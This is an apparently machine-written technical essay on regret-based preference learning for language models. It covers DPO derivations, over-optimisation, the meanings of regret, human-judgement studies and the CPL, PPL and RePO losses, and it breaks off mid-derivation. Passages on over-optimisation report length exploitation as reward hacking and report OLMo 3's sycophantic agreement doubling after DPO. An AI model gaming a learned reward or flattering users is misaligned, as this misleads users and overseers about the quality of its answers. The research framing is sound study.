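# Regret-based preference learning for large language models: sample efficiency, over-optimisation and how to test the claims

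## Preference learning, over-optimisation and the meanings of regret

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system on comparisons. A judge marks the better of two outputs from the system, and training makes similar output more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it late in training, once the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. It suits qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which nobody knows how to write down as a rule. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements are also often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

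The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better. In robotics and simulated games, the pair may be two short stretches of behaviour. The label can come from a paid annotator or another AI model, but sometimes it is assigned without comparing the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open language model. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the "better" response in each pair and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the "worse" one, so the label records which model wrote each response.

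A preference objective specifies how to train a model on such pairs. It consists of a loss, which is a number that training is designed to reduce, and an assumption about what produced the labels. Most objectives assume that labels track reward, a score for how good a response is. A smaller family assumes that labels track regret, roughly how far a response falls short of the best available behaviour, and its proponents claim that it makes better use of data. This section covers the standard reward-based account first because the regret-based objectives reuse most of it.

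### From comparisons to a trained model

Nearly all of this work models the labels with a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

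Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The lower-scoring response therefore sometimes wins, which is how the model accounts for noisy judges. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparisons cannot show how good the answers to a prompt are in absolute terms. The formula also does not specify what the score measures. Regret-based objectives keep the logistic function but apply it to a different quantity.

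Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a training pipeline on this formula. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; here it is the language model, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The developers then sample pairs of answers from this model, collect preference labels, and fit a reward model, a second network that outputs a single number for any prompt and response. Its loss on a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which is small when the network scores the preferred response clearly higher.

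In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so as to increase

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over the answers that π writes, and it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 cancels one unit of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the reference policy, whose text resembles what the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores become unreliable elsewhere. It also stops the model from collapsing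 onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The pipeline is cumbersome because it needs several networks and the language model has to generate text throughout the last stage. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation is short, and the regret-based losses are derived in a similar way.

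For any reward r, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_r, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_r, so π_r maximises the objective.

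The formula is of little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward is β times a log-likelihood ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula the awkward term cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Writing π_θ for the model in training gives the DPO loss for one pair:

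L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

A small β lets training keep pushing the model away from the reference policy long after it ranks a pair correctly. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has brought the preferred response to a log ratio of +2, about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the rejected response to −1, about 0.37 times as probable. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The model's predicted probability that a judge prefers y_w is then σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.55. At the start of training, both log ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69, so a large shift in the two likelihoods has reduced the loss by only a fifth. A predicted probability of 0.9 would require a margin of 2.2, which at this β means a gap of 22 between the log ratios. With β = 0.5, the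 original log ratios would already give a probability of 0.82.

The loss also constrains only the gap between the log ratios. Log ratios of −5 and −8 give the same margin of 0.3, even though the preferred response is then far less probable than it was at the start.

DPO is one of the direct preference losses, which train the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It dates from 2023 and is still used, mostly as one step among several. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines run supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, supplies the reward. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a short DPO run between a long stage of imitating a stronger model and three rounds of reinforcement learning. A gain measured straight after the preference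 stage may therefore not survive the later stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports at least one effect that did survive in OLMo 3, where the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimisation and length exploitation

A learned reward is estimated from a finite number of labels, and the model is trained to produce answers that score well on it. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises this proxy reward while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and checked them against its scores, which they treated as the more trusted "gold"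 reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and two related losses, which use no separate reward model, also produce worse models once the policy drifts far enough from the reference policy.

Length exploitation is a more specific failure, in which a model gains preference score by writing longer answers without better content. It starts in the data, because judges often favour the longer of two answers and a model can learn length more easily than quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found length exploitation in DPO on two standard datasets of human feedback. Evaluators therefore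 often report a length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a rival's, statistically corrected for the difference in length.

The two failures overlap, but fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective in their 2024 experiments, but over-optimisation remained.

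### Three things called regret

"Regret" has three technical meanings in this literature. Each is a difference between the best that could have happened and what did happen, but they differ in what they measure and in what a small value would establish.

The regret-based objectives use regret as a score that explains preference labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a replacement for the partial return, which is the sum of rewards within the stretch of behaviour that a judge sees. Suppose a task costs one point per step until the agent reaches a goal. Any two-step stretch that ends short of the goal has a partial return of −2, whether the agent walks towards the goal or away from it, so a preference model based on partial return gives each stretch an equal chance of being preferred. *Learning Optimal Advantage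 from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assigns regrets to such an example, with 0 for the stretch of optimal steps and 4 for the stretch of bad steps. If regret is the score and less regret is better, the probability that a judge prefers the good stretch is σ(4), or 0.98. Most people would expect the judge to prefer the good stretch, so the example supports using regret as the score.

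Written out for a single action a in a state s, the score is

regret(s, a) = V_opt(s) − Q_μ(s, a)

For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next piece of text. V_opt(s) is the expected total reward from s under optimal behaviour. Q_μ(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in s and then following μ, the behaviour policy, which is the model or person that produced the data. The regret of a longer stretch of text is the sum of the regrets of its actions. Researchers disagree about what to assume happens after an action. The Knox papers assume that all later actions are optimal, which makes regret the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim,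 Cho and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called RePO, assumes instead that the behaviour policy continues. If the best available total from a state is 10, and an action leads to a total of 9 under optimal behaviour but 6 under the behaviour policy, the regret is 1 on the Knox definition and 4 on RePO's.

Knox and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that their regret model reduces to the partial-return model when both stretches start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers from a language model to the same prompt meet these conditions. If the best possible answer is worth 10 and the two answers on offer are worth 7 and 4, their regrets are 3 and 6. The difference is 3 whether we compare values or regrets, so both models predict the same preference probability. A regret objective can differ from the usual one only if the setting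 or the score departs from this case, for example because judges see unfinished answers, the user's replies in a conversation are unpredictable, or the score includes the behaviour policy's later choices, as RePO's does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the main RLHF method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either account of the labels, so the method's success is not evidence for one account over the other.

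Online regret belongs to a different problem, in which the learner gathers its data as it goes. In each round it acts on its current policy, receives feedback and updates. Its online regret after T rounds is the total shortfall from the best policy:

Regret(T) = Σ [ J(π_opt) − J(π_t) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

where J is a policy's expected reward. This quantity answers the question of how much quality a learner gives up while it is still learning. Theorists mostly look for algorithms whose total grows more slowly than T, since the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. If the shortfall in round t is 1/√t, for instance, the total is about 19 after 100 rounds and about 199 after 10,000, and the average has dropped from 0.19 to 0.02. Nothing in the definition says how a judge decides between two answers. An algorithm can have low online regret when its labels come from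 plain reward differences.

The third use concerns a policy that has to be fixed before anyone knows which reward is correct. Worst-case regret is the largest shortfall from the best policy over a set of reward functions considered plausible, and it answers the question of which policy to commit to under that uncertainty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models to keep it small:

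minimise over π: the maximum over plausible r of [ max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ]

Minimising worst-case regret can lead to a different choice from maximising worst-case value, the more familiar cautious rule. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and two reward functions are plausible. Under the first, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Under the second, A is worth 2 and B is worth 3. Maximising worst-case value selects B, because its lowest value is 3 and A's is 2. Minimising worst-case regret selects A, because A is at most 1 worse than the alternative, while B can be 6 worse. The regret calculation starts from the set of plausible reward functions, and the labels used to construct that set may come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of reward.

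These distinctions matter because one meaning of regret is used to motivate another. Kim and colleagues introduce their score by recalling that online reinforcement learning has long used regret to characterise decision quality and learning efficiency, then acknowledge in a footnote that they use the word differently. The theory of online regret does not support the claim that a loss with regret inside the logistic function needs fewer labels. That claim needs its own evidence, as does any claim about over-optimisation.

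### The question to be judged

Sample efficiency means the quality that a method reaches for a given number of preference labels. Knox and colleagues (2023) summarise their earlier experiments as showing that the regret model needs fewer labels, with both human and synthetic preferences. Kim and colleagues argue that RePO builds in a bias that DPO has to learn from extra data. The hope that regret might also reduce over-optimisation rests on a less direct argument. If judges respond to regret, a loss that assumes they respond to reward uses the wrong model of their preferences, and correcting it should leave fewer errors for the trained model to exploit. It is unclear how much this would help. If judges simply like long answers, a short answer will appear to fall short of the best available behaviour, and a regret score fitted to their labels would inherit that preference for length.

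More preference labels also allow a model to drift further before over-optimisation begins. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on how much true reward training can gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. An objective that got more out of each label might therefore also delay over-optimisation, but the logarithm keeps the gains small. Where labels are the bottleneck, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 12%. The limit covers any method of using the comparisons, although the theory also assumes that labels follow reward, which a proponent of regret would dispute.

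Someone choosing a preference objective needs to know whether interpreting labels as regret saves data and whether it prevents over-optimisation and length exploitation.

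## Deciding what a preference label measures

A preference label records a choice but leaves open what the judge was comparing. The candidates are partial return, optimal advantage and regret. For a segment of behaviour that visits states s_0 to s_n, takes actions a_0 to a_{n−1} and collects rewards r_0 to r_{n−1}, they are:

partial return = Σ r_t

optimal advantage of one action: A_opt(s, a) = Q_opt(s, a) − V_opt(s)

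regret = −Σ A_opt(s_t, a_t) = Σ [ V_opt(s_t) − Q_opt(s_t, a_t) ]

V_opt is the value of optimal behaviour, as before, and Q_opt(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. The best action in a state has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative advantage. Optimal advantage and this form of regret differ only in sign, so they give the same account of the labels.

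When each action has a predictable result, Q_opt(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + V_opt(s_{t+1}). The intermediate values then cancel:

regret = V_opt(s_0) − [ Σ r_t + V_opt(s_n) ]

A segment's regret is the highest total reward available from its starting state, minus both the reward the segment collected and the highest total still available from its final state. Partial return is only the reward collected, without the values of the starting and final states.

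Suppose an agent starts 10 steps from a goal and loses one point per step until it reaches it, so that V_opt is −d at a distance of d steps. In one three-step segment, the agent moves toward the goal and ends 7 steps from it. In another, it moves away and ends 13 steps from it. Both segments have a partial return of −3, so a judge who compares partial returns prefers the first with probability σ(0) = 0.5. The first segment's regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 and the second's is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6, so a judge who compares regrets prefers the first with probability σ(6) ≈ 0.998.

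Another candidate is the bootstrapped return, which *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) defines as the partial return plus a value for the final state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and calls the two parts realised and anticipated rewards. In the example, the bootstrapped returns are −10 and −16, which differ by 6, as the regrets do, because both segments start from the same state. But the final state's value can reflect the judge's own beliefs, whereas regret assumes that the judge knows what optimal behaviour would achieve.

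Regret also differs from the other scores when outcomes depend on chance. If a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 1/1000, buying one loses 0.9 on average. A winning purchase has a partial return of 99, and the same bootstrapped return if nothing follows. Its regret is 0.9, the same as for a losing purchase, because regret depends on the expected value of the decision rather than the result of the draw.

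### What ideal labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues (2022) first asked which model would give more informative labels if judges followed it perfectly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels generated by that model for every pair of segments are enough to recover which policies are optimal. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. An optimal segment has zero regret and any other segment has positive regret, so the top-ranked segments are exactly the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are best in each state.

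Labels based on partial return can fail this test in several ways. One is that adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the partial return of all equally long segments by the same amount, so the labels stay the same. In the goal example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step would not change the labels, even though the task would become avoiding the goal instead of reaching it.

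Labels based on partial return can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal odds of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, noise-free partial-return labels rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, so they don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Noisy labels ease this problem because the frequency of each choice carries information about the size of the rewards.

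The remaining failure occurs when the options compared are single actions. The partial return of one action is its immediate reward, so the labels contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. This case includes the usual fine-tuning of language models, which treats a whole response as one action.

The theorem assumes an unlimited number of labels that already follow regret. It gives developers a reason to want judges who label by regret, but whether people do so is an empirical question.

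### How people judged a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which the player drives a van one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. The player loses 1 for a normal road cell and 2 for brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The game ends when the player reaches the destination, which earns 50, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. Subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as dollar amounts, played practice rounds and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short segments each. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

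The partial return model predicted held-out labels with a cross-entropy loss of 0.62, and the regret model with a loss of 0.57. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 gives 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model gave a typical probability of about 0.57 to the choice a subject actually made, compared with 0.54 for partial return. Even the regret model leaves much of the subjects' behaviour unexplained.

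In a second analysis, which held the difference in partial return fixed, subjects still favoured segments that improved the van's position. This is good evidence that partial return alone does not explain their preferences, but weaker evidence for regret in particular, because any score that counts the value of the final state could produce the same pattern.

The researchers then fitted a reward function to the labels under each account, computed an optimal policy for it and scored that policy with the true rewards. With about 180 or more labels, both accounts always led to near-optimal policies, which scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal. With about 18 to 90 labels, regret produced near-optimal policies more often. The average score was almost always higher with regret. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs solely to help partial return,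 which made the comparison fairly favourable to it. Without that batch, partial return led to policies worse than random driving.

They also generated 100 variants of the game and had each model learn from synthetic labels it had produced. The regret model did better at every dataset size. This supports the argument about informative labels but is not evidence of how people judge.

Regret is also harder to compute. Any change to the candidate reward function changes the value of optimal behaviour, so the learner has to keep re-estimating V_opt and Q_opt. The researchers used an approximation and a reward function built from six features, but still found training slower and less stable. Contrastive Preference Learning avoids this calculation by learning a policy directly.

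It is unclear how far the human result carries over to text. The subjects knew the reward function and could see the whole map, so they had a fair idea of what good driving looked like. Someone comparing two essays has no list of point values and may not know what the best essay would contain.

### Taking optimal advantage for reward

If people do judge by regret, most existing systems have fitted the wrong model to their labels. A learner that assumes partial return looks for a function whose sum over each segment explains the labels. Knox and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper that when the labels come from regret, this function is the optimal advantage, which the learner then uses as a reward.

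With an exact advantage function, this mistake does little harm. In the goal example, the learned "reward" is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. From any state, an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by taking the best action at each step, so the optimal policies are unchanged. In simulations, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward, because each step's score already reflected its long-run consequences.

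But estimation errors can make the mistake harmful. Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the function's overall level, so the learner might assign +1.5 to a step towards the goal and −0.5 to a step away, which explains the same labels. Stepping away and back then earns one point, so an agent that maximises its total will repeat this forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still walks to the goal.

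Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with synthetic labels from the regret model. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether the optimal policy ended the task and whether a loop back to the same state could earn a positive total. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, reduced but did not eliminate the error in the overall level.

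Marklund and Van Roy show that the opposite mistake, assuming summed advantage when people choose by partial return, can lead an agent to learn the wrong goals. Suppose one action earns 1 point and ends the task, while another earns nothing now but leads to 5 points on the next step. Judges who see only the first step and go by partial return prefer the 1-point action. A learner that reads their labels as advantages concludes that this action is better and gives up 4 points. Assuming bootstrapped return is safer here because it includes partial return as the special case in which every state value is zero.

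### Why single responses cannot settle the question

Knox and colleagues argue that developers of language models already apply a regret model without realising it. The standard pipeline trains the language model to raise the score of each response as if the conversation ended there. Treating the score as a reward means setting the discount factor to zero and ignoring all later turns, which the researchers regard as an unexplained choice. The same code needs no such assumption if the score is an optimal advantage, because the advantage already accounts for later turns.

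This account of the pipeline is tidier, but it depends on the assumption that annotators judge a response by its effect on the rest of the conversation. *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, a talk on this work, presents that assumption as a hypothesis.

The most common kind of preference data cannot test it, because complete responses to one prompt fall under the special case in which regret reduces to partial return. For a response y that ends the exchange, V_opt(s_n) is zero and the earlier formula becomes

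regret(x, y) = V_opt(x) − r(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the total reward of the response. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt,

regret(x, y_l) − regret(x, y_w) = [ V_opt(x) − r(x, y_l) ] − [ V_opt(x) − r(x, y_w) ] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The value of the best response cancels, much as Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO. The logistic function therefore receives the same input under both accounts, so any dataset of such pairs, however large, is equally probable under each. A developer with single-turn data gains nothing by replacing reward with this form of regret. If two losses built on these accounts perform differently on such data, the difference must come from something else, such as how each loss penalises drift from the reference policy.

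### Where the accounts differ

Partial responses are one exception. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and a judge compares two half-finished solutions. Both have a partial return of 0. Regret as Knox and colleagues define it may not separate them either, because an optimal writer could notice an error in the weaker solution and still reach the right answer. RePO's version can separate them. If the behaviour policy would complete the first solution correctly 90% of the time and the second 30%, and an optimal writer would always succeed, the latest steps have regrets of 0.1 and 0.7.

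Partial return and regret can also disagree about conversations with several turns. Suppose a user asks a vague question. One response guesses at the meaning, which is worth 5 points at once and 1 point over later turns. The other asks for clarification, which is worth 1 point at once and 8 points later. The guess is 4 points better on partial return, so a judge who used that measure would choose the clarifying question with probability 0.02. The clarifying question is 3 points better on regret, so a judge who used regret would choose it with probability 0.95.

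RePO's score can also depart from reward on complete, single-turn responses. Kim and colleagues add up the regret of each step. Leaving aside discounting, and counting any KL penalty as part of the values, the sum for a whole response works out as

RePO regret = V_opt(x) − r(x, y) + Σ [ V_opt(s_t) − V_μ(s_t) ], summed over the intermediate points t = 1 to n − 1

where V_μ(s) is the expected total if the behaviour policy continues from s. The extra terms measure how much worse that policy was likely to do than an optimal writer at each point along the way. They vanish when the behaviour policy is optimal.

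Suppose two answers, each written in three steps, both earn the maximum of 10 points. After each of the first two steps, the first answer's expected final score was 9 and the second's was 6. The RePO regrets are 2 and 8, which gives the first answer a 0.998 chance of being preferred. Partial return and the original form of regret both give 0.5. A judge comparing two equally good finished answers probably would not care so much about what might have gone wrong during the writing.

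### The argument from psychology

Kim and colleagues defend their score by citing research in cognitive psychology on how people imagine the future and compare what happened with alternatives that did not. On their account, someone reading an unfinished solution imagines how it will continue, and may change preference if a bad continuation seems likely. People also consider how a decision could have turned out, so they may prefer a sound decision to one that happened to have a better result.

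The point about imagined continuations is a good objection to partial return, but it supports bootstrapped return as much as regret, because both include what the judge expects to happen next. The point about alternatives is weaker than it first appears. When two segments start from the same state and actions have predictable results, V_opt(s_0) cancels from the original regret formula, so the comparison with the best alternative doesn't affect the predicted choice. For text, that comparison matters only when chance affects what happens next, as with a user's reply, or through the extra terms in RePO's version.

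The argument is also weakest for finished responses, where the judge can read the ending. In the setting that Kim and colleagues formalise, annotators see complete trajectories before stating preferences over parts of them, so they would have little need to imagine how those parts continue.

A direct test would fit partial return, regret and RePO's score to the same human judgements of text and compare how well each fits. No such study appears to exist. Better results from training with RePO would be indirect evidence at most, since a loss can work well for reasons unrelated to how annotators think.

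The closest recent evidence comes from experiments on whether people can learn to follow a particular preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the delivery game again and compared several interventions with control groups. An effect in the table means that labels from subjects who received the intervention fitted the intended model better than the control group's did.

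| Intervention | Subjects per group | Effect when the target was partial return | Effect when the target was regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score beside each segment | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training subjects to calculate the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then labelling in a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No meaningful difference |
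| Changing only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
| Changing only the question, in a game with chance events | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

Subjects generally found regret the more natural standard. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, subjects trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. In the different game, regret fitted the labels of untrained subjects better than partial return fitted the labels of subjects trained on it. Regret training had no measurable effect there, perhaps partly because this left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that regret is tiring to calculate. Subjects in that game rated their skill at it 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return.

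These results agree with the 2022 study, but most of the groups were very small, and the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people from the first question-wording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. The training taught people to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the reward so far plus the best total still available. This score is a bootstrapped return with optimal values, so the training results cannot show that people judge paths by regret rather than by this simpler score. Training people to label text would be harder, because nobody can calculate the correct score to use as feedback. Rewording the question is easy, but asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect.

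Many labels for partial responses now come from programs, so the psychology of human labellers is irrelevant to them. *StepWiser* (2025), which concerns models that judge reasoning step by step, describes labels based on how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. One rule marks a step as good if the estimated success rate is above zero. Another divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and requires the ratio to exceed a threshold. If a step cuts the success rate from 0.8 to 0.4, the first rule marks it as good, while the second marks it as bad at any threshold of 0.5 or more. The first label measures value under the current model, and the second measures a relative form of advantage under the same model. Neither compares the step with optimal behaviour. A developer who uses such labels can read the labelling rule to find out what they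 measure, and choose an objective that matches.

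## Deriving a training loss from the regret model

Nobody can compute V_opt or a Q-value for a language model, because both depend on an unknown reward and on every way the text could continue. A loss based on regret therefore has to avoid using them directly. DPO solves the same problem by rewriting reward in terms of probabilities that the model already computes. Three papers do this for regret, each building on the one before. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL, 2023) rewrites the optimal advantage as a log-probability. Policy-labelled Preference Learning (PPL, 2025) also accounts for the policy that produced the data. Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO, 2026) adapts PPL to language models.

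### From advantages to probabilities

Hejna and colleagues derive CPL from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In each state the bonus is β times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Up to a constant at each step, this is the same as a KL penalty for diverging from a uniformly random policy, so β sets the strength of the KL penalty, as usual.

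The best policy in a state maximises the average of Q_opt(s, a) plus this bonus. The solution has the same form as DPO's, with Q_opt in place of reward and no reference probabilities:

π_opt(a|s) = exp( Q_opt(s, a) / β ) / Σ exp( Q_opt(s, a′) / β ), summed over all actions a′

V_opt(s) equals β times the logarithm of the denominator. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

β log π_opt(a|s) = Q_opt(s, a) − V_opt(s) = A_opt(s, a)

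The optimal advantage of an action is its scaled log-probability under the optimal policy. Suppose β is 1 and a state has two actions, with Q-values of 2 and 0. The optimal policy takes the first with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. V_opt is 2.13, so the advantages are −0.13 and −2.13, which are the logarithms of 0.88 and 0.12. The better action has an advantage slightly below zero because V_opt now includes the entropy bonus.

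CPL puts this expression into the regret model of the labels and replaces the unknown optimal policy with π_θ, the model in training. Leaving out discounting, the loss for a preferred segment (+) and a rejected segment (−) is

L = −log σ( β Σ log π_θ(a⁺|s⁺) − β Σ log π_θ(a⁻|s⁻) )

Each sum runs over the actions in one segment. A developer can minimise this loss with supervised learning, without a reward model, a value function or reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues prove that minimising it gives the optimal policy if there are unlimited labels and the labels follow the regret model.

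The substitution also deals with a problem from the previous section, where comparisons did not determine the overall level of a learned advantage function and an agent could end up walking in circles. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, which rules out adding a constant such as 1.5 to every log-probability in a state. Hejna and colleagues show that any policy learned with CPL, however little data there is, implies an advantage function that is correct for some reward function, though it may be the wrong reward function.

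They also derive a version with a KL penalty for settings with a reference policy. It replaces log π_θ with log[ π_θ / π_ref ], and they describe it as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. Without discounting, it is the same as DPO when applied to two complete responses to the same prompt, because the log ratios of the pieces of text in a response add up to the log ratio of the whole response.

### Keeping probability on the observed actions

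A policy's probabilities must sum to one over all the actions in a state, but the data usually cover only a few of those actions, so their log-probabilities can still shift together without changing the loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which judges compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. The policy [0.5, 0.5, 0] fits these labels perfectly, but so does [0.1, 0.1, 0.8], which chooses the third action 80% of the time even though no judge has seen it. Both fit because the loss depends only on the difference between the first two log-probabilities, which is zero in each case.

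To separate such policies, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's log-probability by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( β Σ log π_θ(a⁺|s⁺) − λβ Σ log π_θ(a⁻|s⁻) )

If training raises both segments' log-probabilities by the same amount δ, the original loss does not change. With λ, the quantity inside the logistic function rises by β(1 − λ)δ and the loss falls. In the example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the first policy has log-probabilities of −0.69 for both actions, so the quantity inside the logistic function is −0.69 − 0.5 × (−0.69) ≈ −0.35 and the loss is 0.88. The second policy has log-probabilities of −2.30, so the quantity is −1.15 and the loss is 1.43. Without λ, both policies have a loss of 0.69.

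The weight is a practical fix and does not follow from the regret model. Hejna and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on preference learning and chose it because it performed best among the regularisers they tried. When λ is below 1, the loss no longer matches the probability that the regret model assigns to the labels, so the proof that CPL finds the optimal policy does not apply. DPO also constrains only the gap between two responses, so the same kind of shift can occur. Its reference policy does not prevent this, because the reference probabilities are fixed numbers in the loss.

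### Data from more than one policy

CPL scores an action by the value it would have if optimal behaviour followed. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that this treats every segment as though an optimal policy had produced it. They use the word regret only for the score with Q_μ that RePO later adopted. Using this score requires a policy label for each segment, which records the policy that produced it.

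Their main concern is what they call likelihood mismatch, where two segments turn out differently because different policies produced them, but the learner models the difference as chance in the environment. They illustrate it with two states, s1 and s2. Data from an optimal policy favour s1, with a score of +20, while data from a suboptimal policy favour s2, with a score of +10. With policy labels there is no conflict, because s1 is better for an agent that acts well and s2 is better for one that does not. A learner without the labels, which assumes that a single optimal policy produced all the data, can only model the conflicting comparisons as randomness, and may rank s2 above s1.

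This could happen if, for example, both policies earn 10 from s2, the suboptimal policy earns 0 from s1, and three-quarters of the data come from the suboptimal policy. Someone who ignores which policy produced the data would see s1 return 20 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 5, which is worse than the certain 10 from s2, even though an optimal agent would earn 20 from s1 every time.

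The labels in this example conflict only if the judge bases them on what each policy went on to achieve. A judge who followed the optimal advantage would credit s1 with 20 even after watching the suboptimal policy fail there, so the labels would be consistent. CPL would then model the labels correctly, and PPL's correction would introduce an error. Cho and colleagues do not test which way people judge, since a trained critic supplied the labels in their main experiments.

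### Deriving RePO's regret

Kim and colleagues keep PPL's definition of regret but replace the entropy bonus with the KL penalty that developers use for language models. In what follows, each action is one token, the unit of text that a model writes at a time. The values now include the penalty, so the behaviour policy's value is

V_μ(s) = E[ Q_μ(s, a) ] − β KL( μ ‖ π_ref ), with a drawn from μ

and the optimal policy satisfies

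Q_opt(s, a) = V_opt(s) + β log[ π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

This is CPL's identity with the reference policy restored. The next step splits regret into two parts:

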